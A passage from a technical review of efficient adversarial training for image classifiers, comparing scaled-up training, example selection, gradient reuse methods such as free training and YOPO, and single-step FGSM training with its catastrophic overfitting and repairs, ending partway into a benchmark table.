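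Xie and colleagues then applied the same rule to five attacks from the previous year's contest. The defence that won that contest, which removes noise from the image before classifying it, scored 0.04%. Their 152-layer network scored 43.1% with adversarial training alone.

### A cheap first stage

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the multi-step search only at the end of training. Their method, AdvXL, trains for a long stage on images shrunk to 112 pixels per side, with one attack step per update, then for a short stage at 224 pixels with three steps. They mostly used vision transformers, which divide a 112-pixel image into a quarter as many patches as a 224-pixel image, so each pass at the smaller size needs about a quarter of the computation.

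To see how much the low-compute first stage reduces robustness, they trained a transformer of about 87 million parameters on ImageNet with several kinds of reduced input. Every version then went through the same second stage. The test used 20 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is standard for ImageNet and half the CIFAR-10 budget.

| First-stage input | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
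|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, one block of patches kept (a quarter) | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 pixels, random patches kept (a quarter) | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the image to 112 pixels saved three quarters of the computation and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Dropping patches saved as much computation but lowered accuracy more, presumably because a small image still shows the whole scene.

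Extra attack steps in the first stage did not improve robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps, although three steps doubled the computation. In the second stage, the same increase in steps raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, it was only 39.3%. The second stage took about 60% as much computation as the first, and spending that computation on a longer first stage instead gave much worse results.

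Wang and colleagues used the savings to train much larger networks on much more data. The largest datasets contain web images with captions instead of class labels. A frozen text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the network learns to match the attacked image to that vector. The table gives some of their results, again under the 20-step attack.

| Transformer | Data added to ImageNet | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy |
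|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 38.6 | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H on ImageNet alone tripled the computation and added 0.2 points. Training ViT-L on more varied images added 1.4 points with no extra computation. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. From the first row to the last, computation grew 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, or about eight points for every tenfold increase. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

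Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier result was 59.6%, from a network trained only on ImageNet with about a twelfth of the computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times the computation they used. The network also set records against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

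Most of this training did not use the full search. The billion-parameter network processed 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then 45 million at 224 or 336 pixels with three steps. Fewer than 1% of the images received the stronger attack, and they accounted for about a tenth of the computation, estimated from the number of patches and passes. Even three steps is few by CIFAR-10 standards. The result is good evidence for adversarial training at scale and for a stronger search late in training, but not for ten or thirty steps at every update.

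In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, half a point more. They scaled up both the networks and the amount of synthetic data. At that scale, the training loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted to the attacked training images, so they had to change the training procedure to limit these problems.

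### How far more computation goes

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much robustness additional computation can buy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, with ten attack steps. They then fitted the test loss with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

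Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones statistically, since poor images raise the loss no matter how many there are.

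According to the formula, with good synthetic images, parameters and images should increase at about the same rate. Ten times as much computation calls for about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% took a larger network, 500 million training images and more than 10²¹ operations.

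The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. At 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the computation used in the record run, the predicted loss is still about a tenth above its floor. Matching human accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This figure suggests that scaling alone is impractical, but it isn't a reliable forecast, because the largest training run behind the formula was many orders of magnitude smaller.

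Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced what looked like a different one. If people could classify all the images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. These figures are rough because only three people took part, all of them involved in the research.

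The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results don't necessarily conflict. The ImageNet attacks had half the budget, and Wang and colleagues had many more real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues studied a single family of convolutional networks on tiny images, and they suggest testing transformers on ImageNet next. Until someone fits a similar formula there, the past gain of eight points per tenfold increase is of little use for predicting future gains.

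### Attacking only some of the examples

Another way to limit the search is to run it in full on only some examples. Ye and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 training time by 22% this way. They estimate how close an example lies to a decision boundary from its margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class.

The probability of selecting an example is inversely proportional to the size of its margin. If four images have margins of 0.2, 1, 2 and 5, the first draw picks them with probabilities of about 75%, 15%, 7% and 3%. The sign of the margin doesn't matter, so the rule tends to skip images that the network gets badly wrong as well as those it gets easily right. The selected quarter of the batch goes through the usual ten-step attack, and the whole batch also contributes its ordinary loss on clean images. Early margins are unreliable, so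 selection is random for the first two passes through the data.

The choice of which examples to attack seems to matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10, attacking a random quarter of each batch gave 30.23% robust accuracy, ten points less than the margin rule. Another rule, which favoured examples whose weight gradients pointed in the same direction as the batch average, reached only 32.19%.

The margin rule may not match full PGD training, although it scored 40.25% to full training's 38.02%. The test attack may have been unusually weak, because an ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under 40 steps of it, whereas Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% with 20 steps. The full PGD result is also low for a ResNet-18, the network Ye and colleagues used. RobustBench lists several ResNet-18 networks above 50% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. Ye and colleagues planned to use AutoAttack too,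 but report only the PGD results.

RobustBench has better evidence that selection can preserve robustness. *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) scores 58.09%, the highest result in the CIFAR-10 table without extra or synthetic images. The leaderboard doesn't record training time, so it doesn't show how much time the filtering saved.

Selection saves time only if it comes before the attack. Mirsadeghi (2026), in *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy*, attacks every example and then trains on those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. The attacks take as much computation as before, and the selection adds more. Training took 3.33% longer on average than standard adversarial training. With TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images,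 it took 37.51% longer.

Mirsadeghi's method, which was meant to improve accuracy, raised average clean accuracy across several datasets and two networks from 53.54% with standard adversarial training to 56.23%, and average accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.68% to 26.36%. Training on a well-chosen subset can therefore improve accuracy even when it saves no computation.

### Who can afford it

Few groups can pay for training at this scale. Xie and colleagues worked with Facebook's AI laboratory, and Bartoldson and colleagues work at a US national laboratory. Wang and colleagues estimate that training their largest models took thousands of processor-days, even with a first stage that uses little compute, and they relied partly on computing credits from Google.

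The CIFAR-10 record is easier to reach. Its 10²¹ operations would take about four weeks on a single processor at the speed assumed in the 3,000-year estimate, though real training runs more slowly. But the whole study, with its hundreds of training runs, took over 10²² operations, all on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

One reply is that a robust network needs to be trained only once. Wang and colleagues offer their trained networks for download under a licence that permits commercial use. The RobustBench leaderboard's home page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, provides a library that loads robust models with a line of code. It lists transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, among their applications. Others can then adapt such a network with a small fraction of the original computation. The AdvXL experiments give this some support, since a short second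 stage of training made a weakly robust network much more robust.

However, that second stage was also adversarial training, on the same kind of images. Fine-tuning a downloaded network without attacks may reduce its robustness, and continuing the attacks still takes K + 1 passes per update, though only for a short time. Sharing also helps most where a public model already exists for similar inputs. A hospital that wants a robust classifier for long electrocardiograms can't simply start from a network trained on photographs. If no one has trained a robust network on such signals, the hospital must run the full search itself or find a way to run it with less computation.

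## The case for reusing gradients

Avoiding repeated work is one way to run the full search with less computation. PGD training uses the attack's backward passes only to update the perturbation, not the weights. In the next epoch (the next run through the training data), the attack on the same image starts again from random noise, even though the network may have changed very little. Several groups have therefore tried to share work between the attack and the weight update, or between one attack and the next.

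### One backward pass for two gradients

The backward pass for a weight update can give the input gradient as well, for the price of one more multiplication at the first layer. Shafahi and colleagues built "free" adversarial training on this overlap:

```
δ ← 0
repeat for N/m epochs:
    for each batch (x, y):
        repeat m times:
            run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ
            g_w ← gradient of the loss with respect to the weights
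            g_x ← gradient of the loss with respect to the input
            weights ← weights − learning rate × g_w
            δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

Here N is the number of epochs in ordinary training. One pass gives an image only one attack step, so the algorithm replays each batch m times to build a stronger attack. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes constant. Every step has the full length ε, and δ starts at zero, so each of its values is always −ε, 0 or ε. The algorithm doesn't reset δ between batches, so the first replay of a new batch uses changes computed for other images.

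With N = 200 and m = 8, free training runs for 25 epochs and makes 200 forward and 200 backward passes on each image, the same number as ordinary training. Ten-step PGD over 200 epochs makes 2,200 of each.

In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, free training with eight replays of each minibatch (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255 was 46.82%, about one percentage point higher than with PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 85.96%, about one point lower. Robust accuracy was much lower with fewer replays (33.92% with m = 2) and no higher with ten than with eight. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 25.88% with free training and 22.76% with PGD training.

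The results on larger images are less favourable. Free training took about two days on four processors to train a 50-layer network on ImageNet, and the network kept 43.4% accuracy against 100 attack steps at a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with two-step PGD training. PGD took 3.46 times as long and reached 36.3% accuracy under attack, while free training reached 31.8% and also had lower clean accuracy. Free training of a 152-layer network closed almost all of the gap in robustness, and by their timings it still took about 30% less time than PGD on the smaller network. But the larger network needs more computation every time it runs.

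Free training is only as fast as the ordinary training it is modelled on. Wong and colleagues objected that it still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, when a well-tuned ordinary run takes minutes. Researchers have since shortened it. *SORA*, for example, uses it as a baseline with m = 8 and ten epochs, or 80 passes per image. Free training is also still used to produce robust networks for experiments, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

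When a batch is replayed, the network sees the same few images many times in a row and may forget others. Shafahi and colleagues tested replay without any attack and found that small values of m did little harm to clean accuracy, while large ones reduced it drastically. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that, with unbalanced data, the network could overfit to whichever category it is replaying.

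Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, also complicates gradient reuse. The layer can use either the mean and variance of the current batch or running averages over many batches. In *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, reusing gradients computed with the running averages made the loss numerically undefined. When the attack used the current batch's statistics, training accuracy became implausibly high, because the network could exploit information that images in a batch leaked about each other. Shuffling the images into different subsets for this layer prevented the leak.

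### Attack steps in the first layer only

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, or YOPO, reduced the work inside the attack itself. A perturbation can affect the loss only through the output of the first layer, z = f₀(x + δ). By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_{\delta} L \;=\; p \cdot \frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta}, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

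Computing p takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, whereas the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n therefore works as follows:

1. Run a full pass and compute p.
2. Hold p fixed and take n attack steps, recomputing only the first-layer factor.
3. Repeat both stages m times, adding up the weight gradients at the perturbations reached along the way.
4. Update the weights once, with the sum.

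Zhang and colleagues count five full passes for YOPO-5-3, which takes 15 attack steps, and eleven for ten-step PGD. They describe free training as essentially YOPO with n = 1, except that free training updates the weights after every replay. YOPO updates them only at the end of the batch because overfitting became a serious problem when momentum, a running average of past weight gradients, built up over replays of the same images.

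The theoretical support comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about the best way to steer a system over time. Zhang and colleagues treat the layers as moments in time and the attacker and the network as opposing players. In the conditions for an optimal solution, the first layer's weights are the only ones that appear with the perturbation. But these conditions describe the optimum, and p changes as δ moves towards it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a frozen p stays accurate for several steps.

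In many image networks, the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. With p fixed, all n steps therefore go in the same direction and amount to one longer step. For such a network, YOPO-5-3 is close to a five-step attack with steps three times as long, and much of its advantage over a short PGD attack may come from its longer steps.

On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes to train and reached 47.98% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.04%. Fewer full passes explain only about a twofold saving per update. The rest presumably comes from training for fewer epochs, which may be possible because YOPO also learns from the intermediate perturbations that PGD discards. Free training with m = 8 took 667 minutes and reached 47.00%. When Shafahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten replays and the same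 network and batch size, free training reached 48.03%, so it is about as robust as YOPO. The computation in every convolutional layer grows in proportion to image size, so YOPO should save about the same fraction on large images as on small ones.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed storing each training image's perturbation and continuing from it in the next epoch. This depends on adversarial examples built for one version of the network still working on the next. They tested this by attacking a network with examples built for its versions from the three preceding epochs. The ratio between the examples' effects on the two versions was above 0.93 for both error rate and loss, where 1 would mean equal effects.

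With one attack step per epoch, the steps accumulate across epochs. On MNIST, where the perturbation limit ε is 0.3 and the step length is 0.01, a perturbation needs 30 epochs to grow from zero to this limit. After 40 epochs of single steps, the attack raised the loss as much as a fresh 35-step attack. On CIFAR-10, where steps can be much longer relative to ε, ten epochs of single steps matched a fresh 12-step attack.

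Random cropping makes stored perturbations harder to reuse. Training programs usually vary CIFAR-10 images by adding a four-pixel border on each side, cutting out a random 32 × 32 window, and sometimes mirroring it, so a perturbation stored for one window doesn't line up with the next. Zheng and colleagues undo the crop and the mirroring after each attack and store the perturbation on the full padded image. The next window then uses the part of the perturbation that falls inside it. Two successive windows share about 82% of their area on average, so most of the stored perturbation can be reused.

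With one attack step per epoch, this correction raised robust accuracy from 42.55% to 50.96%. Turning off random cropping and mirroring instead gave 41.64%. The method also resets all perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because weights change so fast early in training that old perturbations become useless.

Zheng and colleagues ran the main methods on one type of processor with the same network design, and tested each against 20 PGD steps:

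| Training method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 435 | 93.18% | 22.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2,027 | 87.49% | 47.07% |
| Free, m = 8 | 640 | 85.54% | 47.68% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 335 | 86.43% | 48.24% |
| Carried over, 1 step | 134 | 85.71% | 50.96% |
| Carried over, 10 steps | 690 | 83.80% | 54.33% |

The single-step version with carried-over perturbations was 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD and more robust, but reuse can't account for all of that speedup. When both methods took ten steps, and so did the same work per update, the carried-over method was still 2.9 times as fast. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues trained their own method for only 40 epochs but ran the baselines with the baselines' original settings. Cutting the number of steps from ten to one sped up their method by a further factor of five, which is a fairer estimate of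 what reuse contributes. The different schedules may also have affected the accuracies.

On ImageNet at 2/255, the carried-over method with two steps reached 43.5% robust accuracy, about the same as free training, but its clean accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 64.4% for free training. It took 97 hours on one processor, while free training took about 50 hours on four older ones.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts single-step attacks from stored perturbations instead of random ones. It compares using perturbations from the previous batch, perturbations from the previous epoch, and a running average of gradients over all earlier epochs. Reusing the previous batch's perturbations takes little storage, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out that they do not correspond to the images in the current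 batch. Free training also starts each new batch from the previous batch's perturbations.

### Skipping layers that barely change

Within a single attack, the network's activations soon change much less from one step to the next. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) measured how much each layer's input changed between attack steps. In an ordinary 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the last layer's input changed by 39% at the first step they recorded and by 8% three steps later. The changes were even smaller in adversarially trained networks.

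Spiking-PGD, a method from Hou and colleagues, recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a threshold. Otherwise it reuses the layer's previous output. The reused output doesn't depend on the new input, so automatic differentiation would return a zero gradient and the attack would have no direction to follow. Spiking-PGD therefore passes the gradient back through the layer's linear map as if the layer had run.

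During training, the threshold started at 10% and fell to zero over 200 epochs, so the attacks became more exact towards the end. Robust accuracy fell sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and then recovered. With a well-chosen schedule, the final network nearly matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 with less than 30% of the computation. That figure is the share of operations the method carried out in full, not a measurement of time. The substitute gradients still take work in the backward pass, so the reduction in hours is likely to be smaller. The savings were larger at small perturbation budgets, which is encouraging for ImageNet, where budgets are smaller.

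### Out-of-date perturbations

A stored perturbation was a good attack on the network's weights when the algorithm computed it. In free training it is one weight update behind, and in Zheng and colleagues' method it is a whole epoch behind. The old perturbation is still within the budget, so it is valid to train on, but it may be much weaker than a fresh one, particularly since the network has just learned to resist it. Danskin's theorem gives less support for reusing perturbations, because it requires the perturbation that maximizes the loss for the current weights.

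Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran into this problem in a different setting. They split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts, aiming for only a few to matter for any given text. To test a decomposition, an adversary chooses how much of each supposedly unimportant part to remove so that the model's output changes the most. The adversary therefore varies these amounts instead of the input.

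They keep one set of these variables throughout training and update it three times per batch. As in free training, the last update shares a pass with the weight update. They call the procedure efficient but "not principled", because the adversary might get stuck at a local maximum where it no longer finds real weaknesses. For evaluation they therefore start with fresh variables on every batch and take more steps. The adversarial loss was 0.57 in training and 0.93 in evaluation. The two attacks differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the old variables weakened the training attack, but the training loss alone would have made the model look too robust.

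For image classifiers, the tests above also used fresh attacks, so out-of-date perturbations in training couldn't directly inflate the scores. The methods still matched PGD training on CIFAR-10. The only clear shortfall is on ImageNet, where free training scored 4.5 points lower. Possible causes include the older perturbations and the smaller number of epochs.

### Storage

The memory needed to reuse gradients depends on what the method stores. Free training stores perturbations only for the current batch. For 256 ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 39 million values, or 154 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. This memory grows with the input dimension d but not with the size of the dataset. Spiking-PGD also has to store the latest input and output of each layer, which ordinary PGD can discard after every step. These grow with the input as well.

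Carrying perturbations across epochs requires storing one for every training example, so storage grows with the number of examples times d. For CIFAR-10 with its padding, this is about one gigabyte. For ImageNet at 224 pixels, it is about 770 gigabytes before any padding, or a quarter of that at one byte per value. A disk can hold this, but the training program has to read and rewrite part of it for every batch. Medical datasets tend to have far fewer examples than ImageNet, so ten thousand 48-second, twelve-lead electrocardiograms would need only about 12 gigabytes.

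## The case for single-step attacks

Since free adversarial training starts each attack from another batch's perturbations, Wong and colleagues suspected that it works simply because the attack does not start at zero. If so, FGSM training should work from any nonzero starting point, without replaying batches. Their 2020 experiments supported this, and they concluded that one step from a random point is as effective as PGD training. Later tests confirmed most of the time savings but also showed that single-step training can fail abruptly and that the best versions need extra safeguards.

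### One step from a random point

Wong and colleagues use PGD with K = 1. Their algorithm takes one unusually long step of length α from a random start and clips the result to the budget. An epoch takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

A step of length ε from a random point leaves about half of the perturbation's values short of −ε or ε. A step of 1.25ε, or 10/255, worked better. A step of 2ε always puts every value at −ε or ε, and the resulting network had no robustness. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

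| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
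| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The claim that single-step training matches PGD compares it with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. With the newer training schedule, PGD reached 50.69%, so single-step training was 4.6 points less robust but took about a sixth of the time.

Much of the speed came from techniques that help any kind of training. The learning rate rose linearly from zero to 0.2 and then fell back to zero, which cut the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. Much of the arithmetic also used 16-bit numbers. On one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, one-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and six minutes. PGD training with the same techniques needed ten epochs and 17 minutes, so the single step itself made training nearly three times as fast.

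On MNIST the two methods were closer, at 88.77% for one-step training and 89.90% for PGD with ε = 0.3. The networks were small enough for an exact solver to check every possible perturbation at ε = 0.1, and it confirmed robust accuracy of 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD. The robustness of these networks was therefore not an artifact of a weak test attack.

### A sudden collapse

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, plotted how it develops during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The FGSM and PGD accuracies were close at first, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy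 would see a large improvement.

Multi-step adversarial training can also overfit, but more slowly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts the sudden collapse in single-step training with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the network every few dozen batches. Robust accuracy fell over about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two saved versions 100 batches apart, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because once the attack stops doing harm, the network is in effect training on clean images.

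About 16% of the images the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the typical image, starting with those on which the network had been least certain. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, the cosine similarity between the direction of the training attack and the direction PGD would have taken declined from 0.79 to 0.32, which gave a short warning.

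Testing with a weak attack can miss the collapse. Against an attack of three steps, each of size 2/255, the collapsed network's measured accuracy rose to 86%. This is gradient masking, because a short attack follows misleading gradients near each clean image, while a longer attack still finds adversarial examples.

### Why one step misses the worst case

FGSM is exact when the loss is linear, and a small example shows what happens when the loss bends. Suppose only one input value can change, by up to 8 in units of 1/255, and the loss is

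$$L(\delta) = 1.5\, e^{-(\delta-3)^2/8}.$$

| δ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 0.07 |

At δ = 0 the loss slopes upwards, so FGSM takes the full step to 8, far past the peak, where the loss is lower than on the clean input. PGD with steps of 2 goes to 2 and then to 4, where the slope has changed sign, so it then moves back and forth around the peak at a loss of 1.32. Training at δ = 8 gives the network almost nothing to correct, although a change of 3 would probably fool it.

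Inputs like this occur in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls them abnormal adversarial examples because the attack lowers the loss it should raise. It reports that a few appear before the collapse. Wong and colleagues found that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tend to stop between the clean value and the edge of the budget, as in the example.

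Training itself can bend the loss surface. The network has to lower the loss only at the point where the single step lands, and it can do that by curving the loss downwards there while leaving a peak closer to the clean image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that collapse can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter is enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear near an input.

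Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed with Wong and colleagues about why a random start helps. The 2020 explanation was that it makes perturbations more varied, since they can fall anywhere within the budget, whereas FGSM from zero produces only perturbations at the corners. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety could not be essential.

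Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter. Some of the random change points against the gradient, and the step partly cancels it. For a start anywhere in the budget and a step of length α, the expected squared ℓ2 length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

When FGSM starts from a random point and takes a step of α = 1.25ε, the average squared length of the perturbation is 0.79dε², where d is the number of input values and ε is the most each may change. This is equivalent to changing every value by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. At α = 2ε the average is dε², the same as for FGSM from zero, and the random start stopped helping at that step size. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear. Training with FGSM from zero and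 a step of 7/255, without randomness, gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

The same reasoning suggests that large inputs could be harder for single-step training. The error of a linear approximation grows with the curvature times the squared length of the perturbation, and at a fixed ε that squared length grows in proportion to d. The error would grow more slowly if the loss became flatter as images grew, but none of these studies measured this.

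### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to stop training when accuracy against a PGD attack suddenly falls. Wong and colleagues checked for this by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch. The check takes almost no computation, but training ends early, and FGSM with zero initialization reached only 38.86% robust accuracy.

De Jorge and colleagues proposed noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM) in 2022. It draws the initial noise from a range wider than the budget, adds the FGSM step and does not clip the result. The noise can still cancel part of the step, but this weakens the attack less, and the method needs no extra passes. Individual values can change by as much as 24/255 when the nominal budget is 8/255. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that such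 large changes lower clean accuracy. In that paper's experiment, N-FGSM had a clean accuracy of 80.27%, two points below training from an ordinary random start but level with PGD training.

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty that grows as the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget diverge. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. Because the penalty depends on input gradients, training has to differentiate those gradients again with respect to the weights, which makes each update much slower. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients. They report better results in half of GradAlign's training time, and found that adding noise alone also worked.

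ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the network to keep its loss locally linear. It takes two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, and penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from the value on a straight line between the losses at the first two. This requires extra forward passes but no gradients of gradients.

**Adaptive steps.** Zhao and colleagues vary the length of the step instead. Where the random noise happens to point along the gradient, their method takes a shorter step, and where it points the other way, a longer one. They trained eight methods for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 4080 graphics card and tested them at 8/255:

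| Training method | ResNet-18: minutes | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | VGG-19: minutes | VGG-19: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 103 | 80.22% | 45.61% | 137 | 42.41% |
| TRADES | 111 | 80.71% | 45.94% | 149 | 42.67% |
| FGSM, random start | 21 | 82.33% | 42.60% | 31 | 39.23% |
| N-FGSM | 21 | 80.27% | 43.33% | 31 | 40.67% |
| FGSM, start from accumulated past perturbations | 22 | 80.67% | 42.95% | 32 | 40.30% |
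| FGSM, step set by gradient size | 23 | 83.81% | 40.98% | 34 | 37.52% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 51 | 81.46% | 43.07% | 76 | 39.77% |
| FGSM, adaptive similarity step | 22 | 81.78% | 44.65% | 32 | 41.19% |

Training with the adaptive step took about a fifth as long as PGD training and produced a model that was one point less robust. The differences among the one-step methods are less certain, because the study reports only one figure for each and not how much the results varied between runs.

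The new method also works only in a narrow range of settings. Its normal step is 10/255, and at 12/255 robustness fell to 0.01%. A coefficient controls how strongly the similarity affects the step. At 0.04, the chosen value, accuracy against ten PGD steps was 48.53%, but at 0.20 it was 0.70%. The similarity also varies little between images in high dimensions. Random noise with 3,072 values is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so cosine similarities should differ by only about 0.02, and by less on larger inputs. The method rescales these small differences before using them.

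**Averaged weights.** Pan repairs the weights instead of the attack. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, and in his experiment the network with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD while the current weights collapsed. The average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, so a collapse that takes 75 batches affects the average only slowly. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. The loss therefore does almost nothing to steer gradient descent back toward the robust weights.

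His program tests the network after every epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy against PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. However, the reset was triggered in only one of the four protected runs, so there is little direct evidence that it works. Four successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. When the threshold was ten points, that run reset an epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts there too.

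### A comparison under equal conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because schedules and networks differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) therefore retrained about twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data, running each method three times for 100 epochs. The table shows average accuracies under AutoAttack, with standard deviations, for a selection of these methods. The budget is 8/255 for both datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.

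| Training method | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: minutes | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy |
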